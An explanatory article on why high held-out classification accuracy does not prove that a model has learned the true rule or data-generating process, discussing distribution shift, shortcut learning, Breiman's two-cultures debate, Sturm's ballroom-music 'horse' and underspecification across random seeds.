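# Why classification accuracy does not show whether a model has learned the true structure of its data

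## Accuracy, labelling rules and generating structure

A classifier is a computer program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a digit from zero to nine for an image of handwriting. In machine learning, the rule for choosing a label comes from labelled examples rather than being written by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match most of the examples' labels. The result is a trained model, usually judged by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka note in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits.

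The generating process is the whole mechanism that produces the examples, including how the inputs arise and how the labels depend on them. For handwritten digits, somebody wrote a digit with a pen, a scanner turned it into pixels, and somebody else typed in which digit it was. The labelling rule is the part of this process that assigns a label to each input. If people meant the model to learn that rule, it is also the intended rule. Whether an accuracy such as 99.87% shows that the model has found the rule, or even the whole process, depends on what accuracy measures and what "found" means.

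### Training data and held-out data

Suppose a team has 50,000 labelled examples. It uses 40,000 for training and sets the other 10,000 aside. The training algorithm works through the 40,000 many times, each time comparing the model's answers with the recorded labels, computing a penalty for the mismatches (the loss), and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. The team then freezes the model, runs it on the other 10,000 examples, and calculates the fraction it answers correctly, which is the held-out accuracy. Testing on separate examples matters because a lookup table of the training set would score 100% on that set and no better than guessing on anything else.

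Normally the team splits the data at random, so that both parts are samples from one source. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define this as the same mechanism having generated both sets and the same mechanism having sampled them. The team uses accuracy on the 10,000 held-out examples to estimate how often the model would be right over an endless supply of further examples, and the estimate is valid only if the held-out examples come from that same supply.

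Given that assumption, the estimate is very good. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it implies that the chance of the accuracy on m held-out examples differing from the long-run accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 examples and a margin of two percentage points, that is less than one in a thousand. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that this guarantee holds for any model, any training algorithm and any training set. People can therefore score a model without understanding it. But the bound assumes that the held-out examples come from the source on which people will actually use the model, and whether they do depends on how people collected the data.

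Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for treating a test score as an estimate of a model's expected error on data from the same source. The held-out data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A team can easily break the first condition by trying many models on the same held-out set and keeping the best one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the resulting score will overstate the model's accuracy, sometimes by a wide margin. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that even when all three conditions hold, anyone making a stronger claim must add further assumptions and defend them.

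The single source is also often artificial. The handwriting in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the dataset shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that shuffling makes the two sets more alike but destroys the information about which patterns stay the same from one writer to the next.

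A random split can also produce held-out examples that are less new than they look. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a study of small language models on addition, includes a baseline that uses only single-column facts, each giving the output digit and outgoing carry for a pair of digits and an incoming carry. When two-digit sums are split randomly, with 80% for training and 20% held out, the training sums contain every fact the baseline needs, and it scores perfectly. It fails on splits designed around particular digit pairs or patterns of carrying.

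A distribution shift occurs when people use a model on data from a different source than its training data. The shift can change which inputs appear, how the labels depend on the inputs, or both. High held-out accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy after such a shift.

### The bit-string example

A small artificial case makes the difficulty easy to see, because in it the whole generating process is known.

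Each input is a string of 20 bits. Bits 1 and 2 are fair coin flips. The true label is 1 if bits 1 and 2 differ, and 0 if they are equal. The recorded label differs from the true label in 5% of strings, chosen at random. Bit 3 matches the recorded label in 98% of strings, also chosen at random. Bits 4 to 20 are coin flips unrelated to the label or the other bits.

A model that has learned the true rule, "bit 1 differs from bit 2", and a model that has learned "copy bit 3" are both scored against the recorded labels, because those are the only labels available.

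| Rule the model follows | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy once bit 3 is random |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 1 differs from bit 2 | 95% | 95% |
| Copy bit 3 | 98% | 50% |

The true rule cannot score above 95%, because it is marked wrong wherever the clerk made a mistake. The copying rule therefore scores three points higher, and the comparison is fair. Nobody has leaked the test set, the split is random, and a larger held-out set would only make the ranking more certain.

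The right-hand column shows what happens when bit 3 is replaced with a fair coin flip, as if the office had stopped using the stamp properly. This causes both kinds of distribution shift. The mix of inputs changes because bit 3 is no longer related to bits 1 and 2. How the label depends on the input also changes. In the strings where bit 3 and the true rule disagree, the recorded label matched bit 3 about 72% of the time before the shift and matches it 5% of the time afterwards. How the label depends on bits 1 and 2 stays the same, and the true rule relies only on that.

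Arjovsky and colleagues built an image version of the same problem in 2019. They gave MNIST digits one of two labels, depending on whether the digit was below five, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Then they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% under the training conditions and 17.1% on the test set. The best rule based on the digit's shape would have scored 75% on both.

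### What "capturing the structure" can mean

Structure recovery is how closely what a model has learned matches the process that generated its data. People use phrases like "the model has captured the structure" for at least three kinds of match, and distinguishing them resolves much of the disagreement about accuracy.

The weakest is *typical agreement*, which means that the model gives the same answer as the labelling rule on most inputs from the source. Held-out accuracy measures this exactly if the recorded labels are clean, but only approximately if they are noisy. The copying rule matches the recorded label on 98% of strings, but it matches the true rule on only 93.2% (0.98 × 0.95, plus 0.02 × 0.05 for the cases where two errors cancel). The true rule agrees with itself on every string but matches the recorded label on only 95%. So even when the source is unchanged, the copying rule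 has higher accuracy than the true rule but lower typical agreement.

*Full agreement* is agreement with the labelling rule on every possible input, however rare. It is stricter than typical agreement. For example, a model might follow the true rule except when bits 4 to 20 are all 1, in which case it gives the opposite answer. Only eight strings among roughly a million meet that condition. They turn up about once in 131,000 draws, so a held-out set of 10,000 will contain none of them about 93% of the time. For practical purposes, this model has perfect typical agreement, but on a source consisting only of those eight strings, its accuracy would drop from 95% to 5%.

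Even in natural tasks, a model can be almost perfectly accurate without learning the true rule. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical learning, which aims for a small average error on data from some source, from exact learning, which aims to be right on every input. Its example takes a string of d bits, with every string equally likely, and reads the left and right halves as two numbers. One rule outputs 1 when the left number is greater than or equal to the right, and the other only when it is strictly greater. Both rules are simple, and each outputs 1 about half the time. They differ only when the two halves are identical, which has probability 2^(−d/2), or about one in 10^15 for 100 bits. Any learner therefore needs roughly 2^(d/2) random examples to tell the rules apart reliably, whatever algorithm it uses.

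György and colleagues also show that exact learning is equivalent to doing well under the worst possible change in the distribution of inputs, provided the labelling rule stays the same. This is why full agreement with the rule is worth wanting. They concede that full agreement makes sense only where every well-formed input has a correct answer, as in addition. For photographs of cows, there may be no rule beyond the data and the people who labelled them, in which case nothing determines the right answer for an image far from any that people would label.

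The strongest kind of match is *matching parts*, where the model has internal variables that correspond to the parts of the generating process and computes its answer from them in the corresponding way. Suppose the program that generates the labels in the bit-string example computes "at least one of the two bits is 1" and "both bits are 1", then outputs 1 when the first holds and the second does not. A model might instead compute "bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0" and "bit 2 is 1 and bit 1 is 0", then output 1 when either holds. The two give the same answers in all four cases, so the model has full agreement without matching parts, and no test of inputs and outputs alone could reveal the difference. Matching parts does guarantee full agreement, because a model with the same parts combined in the same way must give the same answers everywhere. The model must use the variables as well as contain them,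 since it could compute both without using them and copy bit 3 instead.

The labelling rule is only one part of the process that produced the data. The clerk's errors and the stamp are also part of that process, and a model can apply the true rule perfectly without having learned anything about either. Learning how the data came about therefore requires more than learning the right rule.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "bit 1 differs from bit 2" perfectly. Within a modest limit on complexity, they counted 56 logical formulas equivalent to this rule. They tested two of the formulas by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as each formula predicted, and both fitted perfectly. A separate search found 85 sub-networks that each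 reproduced the rule on their own. The network's perfect accuracy therefore did not single out one explanation of how it worked, even though the researchers could inspect its internals. Toy networks may exaggerate the problem, since the number of rival explanations fell, though not to one, as the researchers trained a single network on more rules at once, up to four.

Larger models can also predict well without recovering the structure that generated their data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict a planet's next position from orbits simulated with Newton's law of gravitation. When a model could use only the last two positions, the researchers could read the gravitational force off its internal activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). When it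 could use the last hundred, they could read off the geometry of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9. This second model predicted better, even though the simulation generated the orbits from forces. Ellipses are still a correct description of those orbits. Reading a variable off the activations does not establish that the model uses it, so some doubt remains about how either model computes its answer.

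### Who needs the distinction

Scientists who hope to extract laws from a trained model need its parts to come close to matching those of the system that generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an orbit predictor that reached an R² above 0.9999 on held-out data. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which did not include the distance between planet and sun. The accurate orbit predictions were therefore not proof that the model had discovered a law.

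People who must rely on a model in new conditions need it to be accurate in those conditions. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model trained elsewhere needs correct diagnoses on scans from its own machines and patients, but it does not need to know the model's internal variables. This requirement is usually weaker than being correct on every possible scan, but it may be much stronger than what the seller's held-out accuracy can guarantee.

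## The case for held-out accuracy as evidence of structure

Good held-out accuracy guarantees a considerable amount, though a hospital may need more than a seller's score can guarantee. People who rely on accuracy also have statistical and practical arguments that it is the best evidence about structure they are likely to get.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model labels all n held-out examples correctly. If its long-run error rate on the source is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the error rate, or 0.03% for 10,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of about 1.2% because it has to cover every possible score. The 95% upper bound is still small if the model makes a few errors. With 13 errors in 10,000, which is 99.87% accuracy, it is about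 0.21%.

Like any held-out estimate, the bound requires independent draws from the source and a model fixed beforehand. Choosing among many models raises the bound less than one might expect, as long as the team fixes the list of candidates in advance. If it tests 1,000 models and keeps one that made no errors, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. The calculation no longer applies if the team keeps adjusting its models in response to the test results.

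A clean test provides evidence about structure by ruling out wrong rules. In the bit-string example, suppose the clerk makes no mistakes and bit 3 still matches the label in 98% of strings. The rule "copy bit 3" would then make about 200 errors in 10,000 strings, and its chance of making none is less than one in 10^87. The same is true of every other rule that is wrong 2% of the time, including rules nobody has thought of, so the tester can exclude these shortcuts without listing them.

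Some wrong rules still pass the test. The model that departs from the true rule only when bits 4 to 20 are all 1 passes because it errs far less than 0.03% of the time. The copying rule would also pass if the stamp always matched the label, however many strings the team tested.

### Breiman's argument and the replies

The best-known argument that accuracy reveals something about nature is in the statistician Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns input variables x into a response y. He divided statisticians into two cultures by how they treat the box. The larger culture assumes a formula for the inside, such as a linear regression, fits it to the data and draws conclusions from the fitted formula. The smaller culture, which he put at 2% of statisticians, treats the inside as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts y well.

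Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions are about the formula, and apply to nature only if the formula imitates nature well. He thought the usual checks could not establish this. He had once simulated data with seven input variables and a controlled degree of non-linearity, and the standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the non-linearity was extreme. He proposed a more direct check, which was to compare the model's output for a case with nature's output for the same case. To avoid favoring models with many parameters, he wanted this done on data not used to fit the model.

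He still wanted to understand the data, but he advised finding the most accurate model first and then extracting information from it. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. On held-out patients, logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4%, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had one of 12.3%.

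Logistic regression also identified different variables as important (7 and 11) than the forest did (12 and 17). When Breiman refitted the logistic regression with only variables 7 and 11, its error rate rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. A forest using either 12 or 17 alone had an error rate of 14.3%. Even logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone (15.7%) than with all 19 variables. Breiman concluded that models with higher predictive accuracy give more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

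The example is good evidence that the forest found more informative variables, but weaker evidence about the mechanism of the disease. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and the error rates do not show whether either affects survival or only accompanies something that does. Nobody knew the true mechanism, so Breiman could check the forest's choice only by making more predictions. He acknowledged in the same article that many models with about the same error can give different pictures of the data.

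In one of several replies the journal printed, the statistician David Cox accepted that pure prediction is sometimes the better approach, for instance in real-time flood forecasting. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions different from those in the data, such as the future course of the vCJD epidemic in the United Kingdom or the effect on American cancer rates of using 10% fewer medical X-rays. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Cox agreed that the best test of a theory is its ability to predict, but he meant predicting in new contexts.

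Bradley Efron replied that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". A post office can use any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. He also asked in what sense variables 12 and 17 were "important". When he and a colleague reanalysed random resamples of the hepatitis data, the analysis selected variable 12 or 17 in 60% of them, but it selected variable 19 in 59%.

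In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox that a model of the process can be useful when the data address a question only indirectly. He told Efron that a model barely better than the baseline deserves little trust about causes, and that a more accurate model deserves more. Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, had objected that high accuracy on a test sample does not guarantee high accuracy on future samples, because conditions change. Breiman also agreed with this, and recommended rebuilding the model with data from the new context.

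His answer to Efron is partly right. A model that predicts much worse than another on the same data has missed something in the data, but what it missed may not be part of the labelling rule. In the original bit-string example, the true rule scores three points below the copying rule because it does not use the stamp, which is not part of how the labels are determined.

Later readers disagree about how much of Breiman's argument to keep. A statistician looking back after twenty years in *The Two Cultures* objected that Breiman had used one part of science to mischaracterise the whole by putting prediction ahead of explanation. A 2020 post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* credited Cox and Efron with noticing the lack of concern for causes, but considered Breiman's advocacy of algorithmic prediction justified, given what researchers now know about combining machine learning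 with causal models.

### Accuracy on the line

Cox and Hoadley were worried about new conditions, and researchers can measure whether accuracy carries over to them. Miller, Taori and colleagues did so in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 trained models. They trained each model on data from one source, measured its held-out accuracy there, and measured its accuracy on a test set from a different source (its shifted accuracy). They then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point for each model.

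Both axes use the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% covers about eleven times the distance of a rise from 50% to 51%. On these axes, the points often fell very close to a straight line.

| Training source | Shifted test set | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | A re-creation of its test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
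| ImageNet, a larger photograph collection | A re-creation of its test set (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

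Most models lost accuracy after the shift, but the drop was predictable, and the models with the highest held-out accuracy generally remained the most accurate. On the CIFAR-10 re-creation, the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy after the shift fitted both old methods, such as nearest neighbours, and new ones, such as transformers. Models stayed on that line when they were trained for longer or on anything from 1% to 80% of the data.

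This is probably the strongest empirical argument for treating accuracy as evidence of structure. If models became more accurate mainly by learning shortcuts specific to one data source, their gains should shrink or reverse on another. In these experiments the gains carried over, which suggests that they came largely from patterns both sources share.

Miller and colleagues also offered a simple theory of why the line appears. There are two labels, and the inputs for each form a round cloud in a space of d dimensions, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. The shift multiplies the centres by α, displaces them in a random direction (opposite for the two clouds), and multiplies the spread by γ. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that random direction, they proved that

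Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The reason is that in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whichever direction the classifier uses, so the displacement barely affects it.

In this artificial world, held-out accuracy measures how well the classifier has recovered the structure, because it depends only on how closely the classifier's direction matches μ. But the theorem assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned, and shortcuts often break that assumption. For example, when the office stops using the stamp properly, the bit that changes is the one the copying rule uses.

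The theory did make one successful prediction about when the line should weaken. It implies that a shift that keeps the pattern of correlations among the inputs, up to an overall scale, should preserve the line. When the researchers added noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, R² was 0.93 if the noise had the same correlations as the images and 0.44 if it was independent at each pixel.

Two of their other results count against reading too much into the line. First, models trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training fell on a different line, losing less accuracy between the original test set and its re-creation. Part of the usual loss therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10 itself. The second result came from Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images and the shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with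 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

### Where the line breaks

Accuracy at the new hospital can even fall as held-out accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training on Camelyon17. They retrained only the last layer of each network, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes gave slightly higher held-out accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they trained 24 versions of the last layer together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. In some networks, both accuracies rose at first, then accuracy at the new hospital fell as held-out accuracy kept rising.

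Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The remaining models formed a nearly vertical strip, with similar held-out accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. Studies that keep only the models with the best held-out accuracy have the same problem, because they discard the models that would reveal a trade-off.

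The researchers found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. They also proved for a simple linear model that adding a misleading feature can reduce error on the source data but increase it after a large enough shift. They admit that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is also avoidable, since methods that build in knowledge of the task have exceeded the highest held-out and shifted accuracies in the researchers' experiments.

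Noisy labels are one cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that label noise combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make the correlation negative, in both synthetic and real data. In the bit-string example, the copying rule is a shortcut that beats the true rule only because 5% of the labels are wrong. If the clerk made no mistakes, the true rule would score 100% and the copying rule 98%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would select the true rule.

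Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears on many popular benchmarks because their shifted test sets lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful. The theory in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* supports this, since it implies that the strong positive correlation disappears when the non-causal cues reverse after the shift. If so, using the line to show that shortcuts are rare is partly circular, because shortcuts did little damage on those tests.

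Average accuracy can hide failures even within a single test set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard shifted test sets contain subsets, sometimes making up more than half of the examples, on which higher held-out accuracy predicts lower shifted accuracy. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the most accurate ones got wrong. The team separated out examples that were simply hard to classify. Such a search could turn up a few examples by chance, so the subsets' size and the similarity of their members matter more than their existence.

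*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found a similar reversal in how well 56 image models could recognise inputs from outside their training source. Recognition tended to improve as held-out accuracy rose to about 76%, then got worse at higher accuracies. The paper attributes the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy but make the model respond more similarly to familiar and foreign inputs.

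More data would not necessarily restore the linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Teney and colleagues doubt this because collecting more data in the same way does not remove a bias in the collection method.

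The measurements in *Accuracy on the Line* cover many realistic shifts, and they still justify expecting a more accurate model to remain more accurate after a similar shift. To conclude that the model has avoided shortcuts, we also need to know that the shifted test set contains enough examples where the likely shortcuts fail. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) make the general point in *Predicting is not Understanding* that we cannot use held-out accuracy to select the best model for shifted data without further assumptions.

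### When the true structure is unknown or unnecessary

Held-out accuracy has a practical advantage over any direct measure of structure recovery because it requires only labelled examples. A direct measure compares the model with the process that generated the data, which people rarely know outside simulations. For example, almost anyone can check whether a model has correctly labelled an image of a seven, even though nobody has written down the exact rule that makes it a seven.

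Breiman had learned to value this as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments, to identify compounds containing chlorine. Paying chemists to examine every spectrum would have cost too much. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure, used 25,000 for training and kept 5,000 for testing. He built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectra, and it was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The questions drew on a good deal of chemistry, but the agency could judge the tree's accuracy without knowing whether its rules matched a chemist's reasoning.

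Held-out accuracy can also show that a model has failed. In another project, Breiman tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. He trained the model on five years of data and tested it on the next two, and it gave too many false alarms. He called the project a failure. Testing on later years was also closer to how the agency would have used the forecasts than testing on a random split of days.

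Even critics of the focus on accuracy accept that many applications need only accurate predictions. Braun granted this in *Machine Learning*, a blog post from January 2011, though he complained that the most successful methods of the time did not understand their data at all. When he urged colleagues to work on methods that did, they usually asked why that would improve prediction accuracy, or pointed out that aeroplanes fly without being built like birds. Braun answered that aeroplanes and birds rely on the same principles of aerodynamics, and that he saw no such shared principles between the human mind and current learning methods.

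## The case that accuracy leaves the learned rule undetermined

Braun criticized the learning methods of his time, but a more general argument applies to every method. The examples in a held-out test come from one source, and many functions give the same labels on that source but different labels elsewhere. The model learns one of these functions, partly because of details that don't affect the score, such as the random starting values of its parameters. The score therefore cannot show which function the model has learned.

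Breiman had acknowledged this variety among equally accurate models, so the dispute is less about the logic than about how often the variety matters. That depends on how much the functions that training produces in practice differ from one another.

### Counting the functions that fit

There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of them. If a dataset labels 10,000 different strings, each of the other 1,038,576 can still take either label, so 2^1,038,576 functions fit the data perfectly.

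This count alone is not very worrying, because nearly all of those functions are random on the remaining strings and would score about 50% on a fresh test. A fairer count includes only functions with a reasonable chance of passing such a test. Suppose every string is equally likely and the labels are clean. A function that differs from the true rule on at most 314 strings, or 0.03% of them, has at least a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 10,000 held-out examples. There are about 10^1241 such functions. But each is right on more than 99.9% of strings, so people who use the model only on strings from the same source can ignore the differences.

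The differences matter much more when the source never produces certain inputs. If the clerk in the bit-string example made no mistakes and the stamp always matched the label, half of all strings would never occur. The data would not limit the labels on those 524,288 strings, so 2^524,288 functions would score 100% on a test of any size. Two of these functions are "copy bit 3" and "bit 1 differs from bit 2", which disagree on every string in the missing half.

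In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) call a function a "false structure" if it agrees with the original labelling function on every input in a given set but disagrees with it somewhere outside that set. They imagine someone learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from photographs in which every fire truck appears with a small horizontal blue line. The word could mean a fire truck, a horizontal blue line, any blue line or any line at all. If the test photographs have the same blue line, all four meanings score 100%. If the line is green instead, "any line" still scores 100%, but the two blue-line meanings fail.

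Thesing and colleagues also conjecture that current training forces networks to learn false structures instead of the real one. Their main evidence is that tiny changes to an image, sometimes to a single pixel, can change a network's answer. This shows that the networks do not fully match the human rule, but they may still have learned part of it.

When several functions fit the data equally well, a learner's inductive biases (its tendencies to prefer some functions over others) determine which one it learns. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) measures one such bias. Suppose a learner sees green diamonds called "dax" and purple diamonds called "fep", and must then name a green circle. Only colour distinguishes the two groups, so the answer should be "dax". If the learner also sees purple circles called "fep",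 colour still fits every example, but the green circle now has the same shape as some of the feps.

In an abstract version of this task, with points on a plane, the extra examples made no difference to a linear classifier but a large difference to a Gaussian process, which generalises by similarity to known examples. The effect on a small neural network was in between. All three had the same training data, so only their biases explain why they treated the missing combination differently.

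### Sturm's "horse"

Researchers who build programs to analyse music have often treated a high score on a labelled collection as evidence of musical knowledge. Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, argued that such a score is not valid evidence. He calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but does not. The name comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators discovered only through controlled experiments that Hans was responding to involuntary cues from his questioners.

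Sturm examined a neural network trained on BALLROOM, a collection of 698 half-minute recordings of dance music, each given one of seven labels, such as waltz or tango. The makers of the collection wanted programs to learn the rhythmic patterns typical of each dance. After training on 492 of the recordings, the network correctly labelled 190 (92%) of the other 206. The same algorithms had won a 2013 contest in classifying Latin music.

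A program could reproduce many of these labels without recognising any rhythm. The bandoneon, a relative of the accordion, occurs only in the tangos, so a program that detected it could label those recordings correctly. Tempo is also strongly related to the label, and a simple classifier that used only tempo got a large share of the recordings right.

To find out what the network was using, Sturm changed the speed of each recording in 1% steps, keeping the pitch the same, until a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. Changes of at most 6% were enough to raise accuracy to 100% or lower it to 14.3%, the level of random guessing among seven labels. Changing the pitch by up to 16% at the same speed made little difference. Speeding up twelve cha chas by an average of only 3.7 beats per minute made the network mislabel them, mostly as tangos, although their rhythm had not changed.

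The result shows that the network's answers depended on tempo or something closely related to it. Sturm chose the change separately for each recording, so the result does not mean that playing everything 6% faster would reduce the network to guessing. He also tested the network on artificial recordings of evenly spaced bursts of noise, with every second, third or fourth burst accented. A network that had learned the three-beat pattern of a waltz should have favoured "waltz" when every third burst was accented. This one did not, and its answers depended mainly on how fast the bursts came.

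Sturm rejects the defence that tempo is a good cue because competition rules set a range of tempos for each ballroom dance. He answers that several recordings in the collection break those rules, and that the stated task was to learn rhythms. Someone searching for music with a cha cha rhythm would get little help from this network. He also points out that a program that recognised rhythms might score lower than one that used only tempo. He thinks researchers should assume that a system lacks the ability in question until they have run an experiment that could distinguish the possible explanations.

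### Shortcuts and the tank story

Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". They describe a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out examples from the training source but fails on data that differ from it systematically, while the intended rule works on both. They focused mainly on what happens when conditions change, whereas Sturm focused mainly on what counts as evidence of an ability. Both concerns lead to the same kind of experiment, in which the researcher alters a suspected cue and checks whether the model's answers change.

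The simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures from the same source, but dropped to random guessing once position no longer indicated the answer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have relied on position. The choice of network therefore helps determine which rule the network learns.

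Shortcuts also occur in medicine. One model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

People often illustrate the problem with a different story, which is probably untrue. In it, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, how many photographs there were, and whether the network had picked up clouds, shadows, the time of day or the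 way the film was developed.

The story may have started at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled suggesting from the audience that a tank-detecting network had only learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone tested this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, but they reported no such failure, and a preliminary study for the project describes a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness. Another popular example, a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, is real but misleading, because its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

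### Changing only the random seed

Some shortcuts come from the data. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they consider cancerous, the most accurate model on those photographs will use the ink. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) wanted to separate this problem from underspecification, in which many models score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. They reasoned that if the data alone caused the defects, models trained in the same way should all have the same ones.

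D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is how many days the person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at once at the peak of the first epidemic, compared with less than 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so the model they fitted had the correct form, but its forecast still depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

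The researchers then tested full-sized networks. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They compared the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on distorted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

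| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, though the increase in variation was much smaller for brightness changes and for ObjectNet. Neither a copy's accuracy on ordinary images nor its accuracy on one distortion reliably predicted its accuracy on another distortion. All the copies did badly on pixelated images, so the seed determined only how badly each one failed.

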